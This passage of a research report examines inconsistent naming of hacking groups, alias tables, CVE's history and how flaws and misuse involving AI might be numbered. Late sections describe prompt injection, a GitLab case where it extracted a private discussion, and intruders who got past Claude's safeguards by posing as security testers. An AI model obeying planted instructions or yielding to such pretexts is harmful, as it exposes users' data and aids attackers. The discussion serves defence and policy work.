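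Techniques are a fairly weak substitute for a name, though. Saha and colleagues found that only 34% of the actors in ATT&CK had used a technique that no other listed actor had. Even after they combined both catalogues and added software, exploited vulnerabilities and further techniques from reports, 64% of actors had no unique behaviour. The BEACON test also used sets of reports already known to cover the same threat, and a program searching an entire archive would find many more false matches.

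*CTIFoundry* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which search and use tools over several steps, on questions about threat intelligence. The score runs from 0 to 1 and drops for both wrong and missing answers. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.610 with ordinary files to search, and 0.829 with a version of the same material in which the aliases were already matched. The second setup also added links between four public catalogues, better search tools and written instructions, and some of the questions were about software flaws and involved no actors, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from matching the names.

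### Do the names delay defenders?

Microsoft's *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming*, which introduced its alias table with CrowdStrike in 2025, makes the strongest claim about harm. It warns that even seconds can decide whether an attack succeeds, and that inconsistent names can "delay response". Just Security also says they can slow defenders and confuse security teams and executives. Roa and colleagues write more cautiously that the ambiguity could lead to late and poor responses. None of the three reports a measured delay or an incident in which a team lost time over a name.

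*Decoding the Name Game* (Welland, 2023), a research paper from the SANS Technology Institute, a college for security professionals, examines how naming conventions affect threat intelligence. It starts from the growing tendency to settle on one name for each group, often one from a well-known framework.

The claim that inconsistent names cause delays is plausible for some tasks and not for others. Suppose a valve manufacturer subscribes to both of the vendors in the pump case. Its firewall can block the addresses on both lists, whatever each vendor calls the intruder. If someone then steals a password, the analyst wants to know what this intruder usually does next. One vendor has described how the group copies design drawings, and the other has described, under a different name, how it hides a second way back in. An analyst who doesn't know that both names refer to the same group may reset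 the stolen password and miss the second way in.

Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals who used paid threat intelligence, 11 in the Netherlands and three in Japan. Thirteen used it to detect intruders on their networks, and three said they treated indicators from paid and free sources alike. Names matter little for detection. But half also used the intelligence to decide which alerts or leads to pursue first, and all 14 valued the context it gave them. They cared a great deal about saving their analysts' time, and an unfamiliar name would use up some of that time.

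Others doubt that most defenders need the names. Andy Piazza of Unit 42 told Cybersecurity Dive that most organisations lack the time to track criminal groups. "You as a defender shouldn't care about that," he said, and advised defenders to work on detecting techniques instead. His employer had agreed to contribute to Microsoft's table, so he had little commercial reason to defend inconsistent names. Forrester's *Decoding The Naming Game* argues that standard names alone will not improve an organisation's security or its response. Piazza's advice suits a small firm that only wants to keep intruders out, but it is less useful to a bank or government agency that needs to know who is targeting it.

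One bank in the interviews, faced with an advanced threat actor, asked four vendors separately what they knew. One had nothing, and the other three each had a theory. The bank's own data showed that one of these theories was completely wrong. An alias table would not have helped, because the vendors disagreed about the facts.

A fairly simple experiment could measure the delay caused by inconsistent names alone. The organisers would time two teams responding to the same simulated intrusion, one using the vendors' original reports and the other using copies that gave each actor a single name. The result would probably depend on whether the first team had a good alias table.

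## How alias tables work, what they achieved and where they fail

The valve manufacturer that subscribes to two vendors can use an alias table to check whether the vendors' different names refer to the same intruder. An alias table usually has one row for each threat actor, with a main name and a list of other names. In Microsoft's table, the row for Midnight Blizzard gives Russia as the origin and NOBELIUM, COZY BEAR, UNC2452 and APT29 as the other names.

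The hard part of building a table is deciding which names belong in the same row. Outsiders do this by reading public reports and noting where a vendor equates its group with someone else's. Vendors' analysts can do it by talking to each other. In the pump case, a volunteer could use only the two vendors' published reports, while the vendors' analysts could compare the exact times of the midnight logins, if their employers and customers allowed it.

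### Tables built from public reports

MITRE builds its table for ATT&CK from public reports. It used to label a group's other names "Aliases" but now labels them "Associated Groups" and warns that it does not present them as exact matches. Some entries explain a specific doubt about a match. For example, some analysts treat APT19 and Deep Panda as the same group, but MITRE could not tell from public reports whether they are. Other vendors have linked APT42 to Magic Hound, but MITRE lists them separately because the vendor that named them tracks them as two groups.

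The old label remained in the data that software reads. A change log from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre affiliated with MITRE, shows that ATT&CK added the name Nylon Typhoon to one of its groups in January 2024, in a field called "aliases". People who read the web page see MITRE's warning, but a program that reads only this field gets the names without it.

MISP Galaxy is another widely used table, which anyone can download. It is part of MISP, an open-source platform for sharing threat intelligence. Malpedia, the malware catalogue run by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, also lists aliases for the actors it links to malware. Roa and colleagues combined these three tables with five others: a community spreadsheet known as APTGO, an encyclopedia from the Thai government agency ETDA, and lists from the vendors Microsoft, Secureworks and Palo Alto Networks.

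| Table | Actors listed | Average number of aliases | Most aliases for one actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISP Galaxy | 341 | 3.55 | 39 |
| Malpedia | 314 | 3.85 | 41 |
| ETDA | 270 | 4.98 | 46 |
| APTGO | 237 | 4.24 | 26 |
| MITRE | 175 | 2.93 | 15 |
| Microsoft | 114 | 3.64 | 14 |
| Secureworks | 106 | 4.75 | 17 |
| Palo Alto Networks | 50 | 4.34 | 17 |

A longer list of aliases is not necessarily better. Of the eight, MITRE lists the fewest aliases on average, which fits its cautious approach, and ETDA lists the most. The tables also disagree on particular cases. Microsoft puts DEEP PANDA and APT19 in the same row, although MITRE declined to match them. A reader who checks only one of these two tables will not learn that the match is in doubt.

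Saha and colleagues looked for open catalogues that indexed many reports, were updated regularly and organised their information into group profiles. They found only two that met all their conditions, ATT&CK and Malpedia. Most alias tables offer much less. According to Roa and colleagues, they typically don't even show which vendor uses which name.

The tables are also not independent of each other. MITRE took the name Nylon Typhoon from Microsoft's table and cited that table as the source. MISP Galaxy includes a copy of MITRE's groups and credits MITRE as the author. A match can therefore pass from Microsoft to MITRE to MISP Galaxy, and a program that counts tables would find three sources where there is only one. Roa and colleagues use such a count to measure confidence in a match. This is a reasonable place to start, but the count can't distinguish three analysts who reached the same conclusion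 from one analyst whose conclusion was copied twice.

### The table from Microsoft and CrowdStrike

On 2 June 2025 CrowdStrike (2025) and Microsoft announced that they would match their names for threat actors. CrowdStrike said that earlier attempts had mostly relied on one researcher or a group of researchers, who had to judge from public information whether two companies were describing the same actor. This time, analysts from the two companies directly compared the threat actors they track. By the announcement, CrowdStrike said, they had "deconflicted" more than 80 of them, meaning they had worked out which names referred to the same actor. The first version of the table listed actors that both companies track, with the aliases from each company's naming scheme.

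The first batch of more than 80 matches covered perhaps a third of CrowdStrike's names, based on the 241 that Roa and colleagues collected. Many of the matches were already known. MITRE and others had equated Cozy Bear with APT29 for years, and Microsoft's table already had a column for other companies' names. Neither company's announcement gives the number of new matches or the evidence for any match. The effort mainly added confirmation by people who had seen the underlying data, which volunteers can't provide.

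Microsoft's table also shows how poorly two vendors' groups can match. In April 2026, about 80 of its roughly 160 rows contained a CrowdStrike name, but those rows had only about 70 different CrowdStrike names because seven names appeared in more than one row. LABYRINTH CHOLLIMA, for instance, appeared in the rows for four North Korean groups that Microsoft tracked separately: Citrine Sleet, Diamond Sleet, Jade Sleet and Moonstone Sleet.

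The table has no column for the kind of match, so an exact match, a group that forms part of a larger one, and two groups that overlap all look the same. An analyst would want to know which it is, because a CrowdStrike report on LABYRINTH CHOLLIMA may concern any of the four groups, and a Microsoft customer worried about Jade Sleet can't assume that all of it applies.

The table also has a few small mistakes. In April 2026, Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation, had its own row and was also listed as another name for Neva Flood. Microsoft had presumably replaced the group's temporary label with a permanent name and left the old row in place.

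### What the other vendors added

Microsoft said at the launch that Google, with its subsidiary Mandiant, and Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 would also contribute. CrowdStrike's announcement didn't mention either company, as Sophos' *Threat Intelligence Executive Report* (2025) pointed out. CrowdStrike mentioned only a small group of trusted contributors, led by itself and Microsoft, that would agree on a process for updating the matches.

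By 1 August 2025, Unit 42 had changed several entries in its public list to begin with the names that Microsoft and CrowdStrike use, each labelled with the company. The entry for Agent Serpens, an Iranian group, starts with "Mint Sandstorm (Microsoft)" and "Charming Kitten (Crowdstrike)", followed by 17 unlabelled names. The labels solve one of the problems that Roa and colleagues found. But another entry misspells Microsoft's name Pink Sandstorm as "Pink Sandstrom", so a program that searches for the exact name will miss it.

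These changes help Unit 42's readers more than Microsoft's. Unit 42 uses the name Cloaked Ursa for APT29, one of the best-known groups in the world, but in April 2026 that name was still missing from Microsoft's row for the group. A few other names in Unit 42's style appeared elsewhere in the table.

Google's contribution is harder to determine. Microsoft's table contains many of Mandiant's APT and UNC numbers, but it doesn't show who supplied them, and outsiders could have copied them from public reports. When Google replaced its names in July 2026, it published a list matching some of its old names to the new ones. Google Threat Intelligence Group also said that its platform would preserve other vendors' aliases. TechRadar's *Google has a new way of talking about the latest cyber threats* pointed out that the announcement did not mention the joint effort, even though The Register had reported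 in 2025 that Google and Mandiant were keen to adopt the Microsoft-led scheme. Google may still be contributing privately, but its new names gave the public another set to match.

Microsoft now does most of the visible maintenance. It keeps the web page and a machine-readable file, and has published a downloadable spreadsheet dated 6 March (Microsoft, 2026). CrowdStrike also offers a spreadsheet in its announcement, but describes the matches shown there as a sample. The table doesn't show who last checked each row or when, or whether the planned working group has agreed on a method for adding and correcting matches.

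### Evidence that people use the tables

Several companies have built aliases into their products. Microsoft's customers can run a short query to find every row of its alias table that contains a given name. In Microsoft's example, searching for ZINC returns Diamond Sleet. Cloudflare announced on 3 February 2026 that it had added an "Also known as" field to its records of threat events, which customers can see on their dashboard or retrieve with their own software (*Threat actor identification with "also known as" aliases*, 2026). Secureworks has published an alias table since 2020. Sophos, which now owns Secureworks, was still working in 2025 to match Secureworks' names with its own cluster numbers.

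This suggests vendors believe their customers want aliases. It doesn't show how often anyone looks at them, or whether defenders acted differently as a result. Microsoft and CrowdStrike promised faster decisions, but neither has published response times from before and after the table.

The evidence from research is better. Yin and colleagues labeled their malware collection using alias lists from ATT&CK, Malpedia and vendors. They cleaned up the names much as Roa and colleagues did, then merged records whose alias lists shared enough names, giving more weight to sources they considered authoritative. They sent ambiguous cases to experts. To look up a new name, their software compares its spelling with names already on file. It automatically accepts matches that are at least 95% similar and refers those between 80% and 95% to an analyst.

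The three analysts who reviewed the doubtful matches worked alone at first and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Their review led to changes in about 5% of cases. Their agreement is encouraging, but three people reading the same public reports can agree and still be wrong about who was behind an attack.

The procedure brought only 45 of the 401 records with inconsistent names, or 11%, under a standard name. Standard names grouped together a larger share of malware samples, 36%, probably because the successful matches involved well-documented actors with a lot of malware. If so, alias tables help most with the groups that are already widely covered.

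### Chaining

Microsoft's query looks up one name at a time and returns the matching rows. A person who searches for LABYRINTH CHOLLIMA gets four rows and can see that they need explaining. Software that combines several tables usually chains the matches, as Roa and colleagues' program did, on the rule that if A is B and B is C, then A is C. Adding every such conclusion produces the transitive closure of the matches.

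Chaining is useful because no single table has all the names. A reader who knows that Cozy Bear is APT29 and that APT29 is Cloaked Ursa can correctly infer that Cozy Bear is Cloaked Ursa. But this reasoning holds only if the two names in every link refer to exactly the same actor. If A only overlaps with B, and B with C, then A and C may have nothing in common.

Linking rows that share a name can produce errors even within a single table. A program that did this with Microsoft's table would merge the four North Korean groups that share the name LABYRINTH CHOLLIMA. It would also link Heart Typhoon (APT17) to Leopard Typhoon (the Winnti Group) because both rows list KAOS, and Leopard Typhoon to Brass Typhoon (APT41) because both list WICKED PANDA. All three would then be treated as one actor, although Microsoft tracks them separately.

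Adding a second table makes this worse. Unit 42 lists "Lazarus" as another name for both Jumpy Pisces and Slow Pisces because it believes both groups split off from Lazarus. It also matches Jumpy Pisces with Microsoft's Onyx Sleet, and Slow Pisces with Jade Sleet. A human reader will understand that Lazarus is the parent of the two groups, but a program that chains aliases will treat all five names as one group. Through Microsoft's table, it will also add Diamond Sleet, which has Lazarus among its aliases.

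The largest example comes from the biggest alias group that Roa and colleagues found. It combines names for North Korean groups, including Lazarus and Andariel, with names for Chinese groups, such as APT15 and APT41. The only link between the two sets is a Secureworks profile that lists Dark Seoul as an alias of its group BRONZE EDISON. Dark Seoul is the name of an operation usually linked to the North Korean groups, while Secureworks uses BRONZE for Chinese ones.

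The damage is easy to calculate. In a group of n names, each name can form a pair with n − 1 others, and halving the total avoids counting every pair twice, which gives n × (n − 1) / 2 pairs. Roa and colleagues did the calculation with 514 names. (They put the size of the group at 520 elsewhere in the study, but only 514 fits the other figures.)

| | Names | Pairs of aliases |
|---|---|---|
| With the link | 514 | 131,841 |
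| Without the link, larger group | 400 | 79,800 |
| Without the link, smaller group | 114 | 6,441 |
| Without the link, both groups | 514 | 86,241 |

Cutting the link removes 45,600 pairs, or about 35% of the total, because the link had matched each of the 400 names on one side with each of the 114 on the other. A program inferred from one line in a profile that Lazarus was APT41, along with tens of thousands of other matches, although nobody at Secureworks had claimed that the two were the same.

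A false link creates more errors when it joins larger groups of names. For example, falsely linking two groups of three names creates nine false pairs, while falsely linking two groups of 100 creates 10,000. Well-known actors have the most names, so mistakes involving them do the most harm.

Removing the Dark Seoul link doesn't fix the whole group, either. The larger part still has 400 names, far too many for one actor, and includes several groups that vendors have always considered separate. Many of the 86,241 remaining pairs must therefore be wrong too.

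### Finding the bad links

Roa and colleagues suggest looking for bridges (also called cut edges), which are links whose removal would split a group in two. A program can list every bridge in a large graph very quickly, and people can then check the sources. In the Dark Seoul case, this leads directly to the Secureworks profile.

Most bridges are harmless, though. If an actor has one main name and one obscure alias that appears in a single table, the link between them is a bridge, and it may well be correct. A possible refinement is to multiply the number of names on each side of every bridge and check the links with the largest results first. The Dark Seoul link would score 45,600, while a link to a lone alias in a group of ten names would score nine.

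The method also misses some errors. If two false links join the same two groups, removing either one leaves the groups connected through the other, so neither is a bridge. Even when the method finds a bridge, public information usually isn't enough to tell whether the match is wrong, as Roa and colleagues acknowledge. Dark Seoul is a relatively easy case because the two sides belong to different countries. Microsoft's table also lists the name under Onyx Sleet, which is North Korean. A doubtful link between two Chinese groups would be much harder to judge.

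### An operation, a shared name and a tool

Many bad links arise because a table can record only one kind of relationship between two names, so an operation, a piece of malware and a parent organisation can all end up listed as aliases. Three cases from the study by Roa and colleagues show how this happens.

In 2016 the American government gave the name Grizzly Steppe to Russian hacking that included an intrusion into a political party. According to its report, two groups got into the party's systems, APT29 in the summer of 2015 and APT28 in the spring of 2016. Someone then entered Grizzly Steppe in MISP Galaxy as an alias of APT29. Because the name was also linked to APT28, the software merged two of the most thoroughly studied groups in the field.

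That link appears in only one of the eight tables, which is a warning sign. A stronger sign is that Mandiant gave the two groups different names. A program could flag any merger that puts two permanent names from the same vendor in one group. It would have to ignore temporary labels and retired names, because a vendor can legitimately have several of those for one actor. Roa and colleagues don't test such a rule, but it would have caught this error and would also flag Microsoft's row for Circle Typhoon, which contains both APT6 and APT27.

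In the second case, two different operations happened to have the same name. ETDA's encyclopedia lists an Operation Daybreak under DarkHotel, dated December 2015, and another under APT37, dated March 2016. Both exploited a previously unknown flaw in Adobe's Flash Player, so they are easy to confuse. ETDA added a note to each entry saying they were different. The notes were written for people, and one of the alias tables left them out. That table linked the name to both groups, so the software merged the groups.

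Winnti is the most difficult of the three. Analysts once thought that only one group used this tool, and by the time they corrected the mistake, vendors had published years of reports about the "Winnti Group" and the alias tables had incorporated them. For example, APTGO links Axiom to the "Winnti Umbrella", a link that goes back to a series of reports that the security company Novetta published in April 2015. MITRE now considers Axiom and the Winnti Group probably distinct, because the reports on them describe different methods and targets.

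The names around Winnti are linked to each other so heavily that Roa and colleagues could find no clear boundaries between groups, and removing a single link would not separate them. Many of the links were reasonable when analysts made them. To repair this part of the graph, somebody would have to reread the old reports and decide whether each one used "Winnti" to mean the tool, one group or several groups. Some of those reports probably don't contain enough detail to decide.

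The people who maintain alias tables do correct them. MITRE's catalogue now has a note, recorded by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, that people had confused Saint Bear with Ember Bear, and that the two differ in behaviour, tools and targets. A mistake can be copied into other tables in seconds, but nothing alerts their maintainers when it is corrected, so they have to notice the correction themselves.

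### Translate the names or replace them?

All of these problems come from translating between names, but the vendors mostly don't think the industry should agree on a single set. Microsoft said that its effort with CrowdStrike was not about creating a single standard, and CrowdStrike said that such a standard "is not practical and may not be possible". Sophos welcomed the table but warned that one-to-one matches are hard to maintain, because groups cooperate with each other and change their methods and aims, and what a vendor can see changes too. Sophos also expected further progress to be difficult as long as vendors needed to protect their telemetry and intellectual property.

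Just Security's essay welcomed the table as a first step but argued that cross-references alone would not be enough. It called for a single public naming system that no vendor owns and asked governments to publish attributions sooner. To put pressure on vendors, it suggested that public contracts, insurers' criteria for selling cyber insurance, and programmes in which governments and companies share intelligence could favour those that use the standard names.

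These measures would probably get vendors to use agreed names, since a vendor that wants a government contract can easily print one on its reports. They would do much less to improve the judgement behind the name, because a contract doesn't help an analyst tell whether two clusters are the same group. They might even do some harm, because a vendor that must choose a standard name before it has enough evidence may pick the nearest one, and a table would then record the guess as a match.

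The research firm Forrester takes a middle position. It expects vendors to keep their own names and methods, and thinks any standard has to allow for exceptions. It wants a free service that software can query to match every alias to one identifier. A neutral organisation would run it in the long term, since vendors have an interest in promoting their own brands. Forrester also insists that the service cover vendors that don't take part, because customers would otherwise have to keep a second table for those vendors.

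Separating the identifier from the name is a good idea, because customers could keep saying Fancy Bear and a vendor could change its naming scheme without breaking anyone's records. But a neutral keeper would still have to find out which names match. If it relied on public reports, it would be in the same position as MITRE, which already gives every group a number (APT29 is G0016). Unit 42 lists some of these numbers among a group's other aliases. To do better than MITRE, the keeper would need evidence that vendors don't publish. Microsoft and CrowdStrike could compare some of what they knew because they dealt with each other directly, and it is far from clear that they would show as much to a third party.

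MISP's community has tried to reduce the number of new names. *Recommendations on Naming Threat Actors* (Dulaunoy and Bourmeau, 2024) sets out rules for anyone about to name a group. They should first check a public list such as MISP Galaxy, and must reuse the existing name if the group is already there. A new name should be a single word, or several parts joined by dashes, and must not be a dictionary word or come from the group's tools or techniques. Dulaunoy and Bourmeau also recommend a public registry, and complain that vendors rarely explain how they chose a name or record when they did so.

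Several of these rules would prevent problems that the tables now have to handle. The ban on naming groups after tools would have ruled out Winnti. The guideline's own example is Turla, which is the name of both a group and a piece of malware. The ban on dictionary words makes names easier to search for. Microsoft's row for Mulberry Typhoon includes the alias Bottle, and an analyst who searches an archive for that word will get many results unrelated to the group.

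The large vendors have not followed the guideline. Dulaunoy and Bourmeau (2020) published the first draft in June 2020, and the December 2024 version is still a non-binding draft. Microsoft switched to pairs of ordinary words in 2023. The guideline gives APT-1 as an example of a good name, but in July 2026 Google began replacing names of that form with names like ICE RELIC.

The guideline's most important rule also assumes that analysts can tell whether two groups are the same, which is what vendors find hardest. An analyst must reuse an existing name if the group matches one already on the list, but in December 2020 the companies investigating SolarWinds could not tell whether the intruders were APT29. The guideline would have allowed them to create new names, as they did. Roa and colleagues think the industry could conceivably agree on a naming convention, but that vendors would be very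 unlikely to adopt it while their telemetry stays private. Until that changes, they expect better tables to be "marginally useful" for some purposes.

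## Why software flaws got a common number and hacking groups did not

Before 1999, security organizations gave the same software flaw different names, as they still do with hacking groups. A flaw discovered in 1991 let intruders get into NFS, a system for sharing files over a network, by guessing the codes that identify files. The security company ISS listed it as "nfs-guess", while another company's product, CyberCop Scanner, listed it as "NFS file handle guessing check". CERT, the emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University, covered it along with other flaws in an advisory called "SunOS NFS Jumbo and fsirand Patches". To find out whether all three covered the same flaw, people had to read each description.

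In *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (1999), Mann and Christey used this example to argue for a single public list. That list, now called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), held 327,000 records by April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

### How CVE began

Mann and Christey worked at MITRE, which wanted to combine the results of its security tools in one database. Each tool had its own list of flaws, and even counting the flaws was difficult. For the Network File System (NFS), CyberCop had 13 checks, the ISS database returned 20 entries and a third database returned four.

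One solution was to match every pair of databases, but n databases have n × (n − 1) / 2 pairs. Matching each database to one common list takes only n matches. Roa and colleagues identified 17 naming schemes for threat actors, which would need 136 tables to match in pairs but only 17 to match to a common list.

Mann and Christey wanted the list to contain only a unique name for each flaw and a description that distinguished it from the others. MITRE had tried to record exactly which operating systems each flaw affected and had given up for the time being. They argued that every additional field gave people something else to disagree about. They pointed out that Lavoisier and his colleagues listed 33 chemical elements in 1787, more than 80 years before Mendeleev arranged the elements in a table.

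They also expected that some entries wouldn't match exactly, so they proposed three relations: two entries could be equal, one could include the other, or they could overlap. They recognised that if A overlaps B and B overlaps C, A and C may not overlap. The table Microsoft and CrowdStrike published 26 years later doesn't distinguish overlaps from exact matches.

Mann and Christey presented the idea at a Purdue University workshop in January 1999, and MITRE released the list that September. Security companies immediately announced compatible products, according to Route Fifty's *Mitre publishes a dictionary of security threats* (2000). Marcus Ranum, who ran the security company NFR, was less keen. He thought CVE might be a good start but probably wouldn't have his team convert its 500 or more alerts "unless there's a huge demand for it", as quoted in Doty's mailing list message *The Common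 Vulnerabilities and Exposures taxonomy* (1999).

Demand for a common numbering system seems to have developed. *Use of the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Vulnerability Naming Scheme*, Mell and Grance's guidance for the American standards agency NIST, described CVE as an emerging standard that the security industry had widely accepted. The programme for evaluating CVE-compatible products was still growing in January 2006, according to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Happy Birthday, CVE!* (2006).

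### Who issues the numbers, and what counts as one flaw

MITRE no longer issues all the numbers itself. By the end of March 2026, 502 organisations could issue them, including software companies, research teams and national response teams. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), each organisation has a defined scope. The one whose scope best fits the flaw, often the company that makes the software, gets the first chance to number it. If the flaw is already public and that organisation refuses or does not reply within 72 hours, a supervising body decides whether the flaw is real. If it is, the supervisor has up to 72 more hours to get someone else to number it.

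An organisation can also reserve a number before it announces a flaw, so the first public report can include it. By contrast, MITRE created its catalogue entry for APT29 in 2017, when the group had been active for at least nine years and had several names.

The issuer counts two bugs as separate flaws if someone could fix each of them independently. Suppose researchers report that one bug in the pump maker's file server lets a stranger read private folders and another lets a stranger crash the machine. If the server's maker could fix either bug without fixing the other, each gets a number. If the crash can happen only because of the error that exposes the folders, the two bugs count as one flaw and get one number. The CVE Program's *CVE Counting* (2016) proposed this test to replace counting by type of flaw.

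The rules also cover cases where the issuer is unsure how many numbers to assign. If it is unclear whether two bugs can be fixed separately, they should share a number. If it is unclear whether two products contain the same faulty code, each should get its own. An issuer that guesses wrong can later split a number or withdraw a duplicate, but must publicly explain any withdrawal. Anyone who disagrees can open a dispute.

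### Funding and control

CVE depends on one sponsor, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which pays MITRE to run it. In April 2025, MITRE warned that the money would run out the next day. CISA extended the contract late that night (Nextgov, *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse*, 2025). The extension lasted 11 months, under a contract worth $57.8 million (CADE, *CISA extends MITRE’s CVE program for 11 months*).

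The two organisations have since renegotiated. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that CVE appears to have moved from leftover funds to a protected line in CISA's budget. The contract is still secret, even from CVE's 24-member board, which mostly gives advice while MITRE makes the final decisions.

The scare led some board members to set up a CVE Foundation and look at other ways to run the programme. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, unveiled its own vulnerability database shortly afterwards, although CERT-EU's *CVE* notes that the project had begun well before the scare. There have reportedly been discussions about having an EU law refer to ENISA's identifiers instead of CVE's. A flaw could then have two official numbers. That would be a nuisance, but two public lists of flaws are much easier to match than two vendors' private clusters.

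*Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a plan to write that role into law. By August, officials were warning that rigid rules could stop CVE from adapting (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*).

The CVE programme is having to adapt quickly. It had published more than 67,000 new records by mid-September 2026, compared with 48,171 in all of 2025. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) cites a forecast of 96,000 for the year and attributes the growth to AI-assisted research. CISA published a plan for better records in September, but *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that experts were sceptical, partly because the plan did not deal with identifiers for the affected products, which still lack common names.

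### Why malware names stayed inconsistent

Two similar efforts for malware were much less successful. In the early 1990s the Computer Anti-virus Research Organization (CARO) proposed a convention for naming viruses. In 2005 MITRE launched the Common Malware Enumeration, which gave shared numbers to some of the most prominent malware, but it stopped issuing them within a few years. Roa and colleagues call CARO's convention influential, but point out that researchers still need special software, such as AVClass and Euphony, to reconcile the labels that antivirus products give to malware.

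Private evidence can't fully explain this. Two antivirus companies can confirm that they have the same file by comparing hashes, but changing a single character in the file changes the hash. The companies still have to decide which family the file belongs to and how much a program can change before it counts as something new. Malware has no equivalent of the test for software flaws, which is whether two bugs can be fixed separately.

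A convention like CARO's also can't settle these disagreements by itself, because two companies can follow its rules for forming names and still choose different names for the same program. Antivirus products have to label a file as soon as they detect it, so waiting for an outside body to assign a number was probably never practical for most malware.

### What a common number needs

The comparison suggests that a common number works best when outsiders can examine what it refers to and have a practical test for telling one case from another. The number should also be neutral and available before other names spread, someone must be able to settle duplicates, and users have to want to use it. CVE meets all of these conditions, but it is the only clear success, so it is hard to say which are essential.

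Being able to examine the object is not enough, since malware can be examined too. But it still matters a great deal because it makes the other decisions easier to check. CVE's rules even discourage numbering flaws in products that were never publicly available. If an issuer wrongly merges two flaws, another researcher can test the software and show the mistake. Researchers usually can't run such a test on hacking groups because the telemetry is private.

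Neutral numbers alone don't achieve much either, as MITRE's numbers for hacking groups show. But they can coexist with catchy names. People still call a 2014 flaw Heartbleed, and anyone who needs to be exact can use CVE-2014-0160.

Mann and Christey thought that commercial rivalry might make "a single neutral authority" necessary to settle conflicts. CVE shows that this authority doesn't have to assign every number itself, since software companies can number flaws in their own products as long as someone else can step in. It also doesn't have to be perfectly independent, because CVE has a contract with the American government.

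The evidence on customer demand is mixed. Ranum said he would wait for demand, but other companies announced compatible products as soon as the list came out, before customers had much time to ask for them. Those companies may have expected customers to want compatibility. A customer who reads about a flaw needs to know whether a particular update fixes it, and can use a shared number to check directly. Knowing a hacking group's name is less immediately useful to most customers, which may be why they have put up with inconsistent names for so long.

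### Numbers for flaws in AI

CVE already covers some flaws in AI products, and its rules forbid issuers from refusing a number solely because the technology is AI. One example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre (CIRCL), describes a standard category for this type of weakness. CIRCL also carries a CVE record for a case in GitLab, a service for software developers, where an attacker could use prompt injection to extract a private discussion. Like any other CVE record, it lists the affected versions and credits the person who found the flaw.

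Jailbreaks, which are prompts or methods that get a model past its safeguards, are harder to classify. An important similarity to software flaws is that another researcher can try the same prompt on the same model. Reproducing the result may take many attempts because a model's answers vary. If the lab changes or withdraws the model, outsiders can no longer repeat the test unless they have their own copy.

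It is much less clear what counts as one jailbreak. The GTG-1002 intruders got past Claude's safeguards by posing as security testers, and a thousand differently worded prompts might have done the same. If a lab retrained the model to refuse 950 of them (an invented figure), it would be unclear whether the lab had fixed one flaw, 950 flaws, or part of one. Mann and Christey faced a similar problem with software and settled it by following the level of detail that existing tools used, but jailbreaks don't yet have an obvious equivalent.

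Some of CVE's rules may also exclude jailbreaks. Issuers should not count bypassing an "inherently imperfect" defence as a flaw, unless the defence is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific flaw in how it was built. A lab could plausibly call most of its safeguards inherently imperfect. But CVE's definition of a flaw also includes behaviour that allows someone to violate a security policy, and issuers who remain undecided should assign a number, so someone could also argue for numbering a jailbreak.

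The CVE programme has been trying to clarify when AI flaws should get numbers. Specialists in AI and software flaws formed a CVE working group in August 2024, according to *No CVE, No Problem*, a post by the security company Zafran. According to CVE Board minutes, the group has drafted a playbook on the question, and most problems arise in applications that use models rather than in the models themselves. CIRCL's page on prompt injection includes a similar warning that a jailbreak may have a different underlying weakness. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, analysed AI-related records from 2021 to 2025 because it was still unclear whether CVE was ready for such flaws.

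The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a more specialised alternative, classifies AI failures by the stage of development at which they arise and gives each entry its own number. Zafran describes AVID as a constructive effort but complains that AI-specific problems still lack identifiers like CVE's and that this delays fixes. Zafran sells security products, which gives it some interest in making this claim, and it does not measure the delay.

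AI labs are also becoming more involved in CVE, mainly because their models find flaws in other companies' software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let them number such flaws for six months. They would need reproducible evidence, human checks and a search for duplicates. If the software's maker issues its own CVE numbers, they would have to leave the numbering to that company. In August 2026 the CVE Board (2026) confirmed that the existing rules still apply and asked for a small group to review duplicates and credit. The pilot does not settle how to number jailbreaks in the labs' own models.

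Records of flaws may be politically easier to collect than records of harm. McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that companies hesitate to document harms because the records could help people sue them, whereas governments have long collected security flaws, with CVE as a precedent. McGregor therefore advises governments to start with AI security incidents.

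Misuse actors fit the CVE model badly. A second lab can test a jailbreak, but it can't identify the person who used it that way. For that, it would need the first lab's prompts and account data, or some way to compare them with its own.

Numbering the jailbreak could still help. Suppose both labs in the pump case recorded that their user had got past the safeguards with the same numbered jailbreak. If it had appeared nowhere else, the labs would have a good reason to compare the two cases. The match would mean very little if the method had been circulating on public forums, just as it would if two attackers had used the same free hacking tool.

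## How AI labs name the people who misuse their models

If both labs in the pump case published reports, a reader might not realise that the labs had banned the same user, because their labels could refer to different kinds of thing. Anthropic gives actors numbers, while OpenAI mostly names operations. Google and Microsoft use the names their security teams already give threat actors, whether or not AI was involved.

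### Numbers, nicknames and borrowed names

Anthropic's labels begin with GTG, short for Generative Threat Group, its internal term for an actor it has seen abusing AI. Anthropic doesn't explain the digits, but the roughly 40 numbers in its September 2026 report seem to follow a pattern. The first digit is usually 1 for China, 2 for Russia and 3 for Iran, and most other numbers start with 5 or 8. The second digit seems to show the kind of misuse: 0 for hacking, 4 for influence operations and surveillance, 5 for fraud, 6 for illicit distillation and 7 for weapons. GTG-27005, for example, is a team in Russia that wrote software for attack drones.

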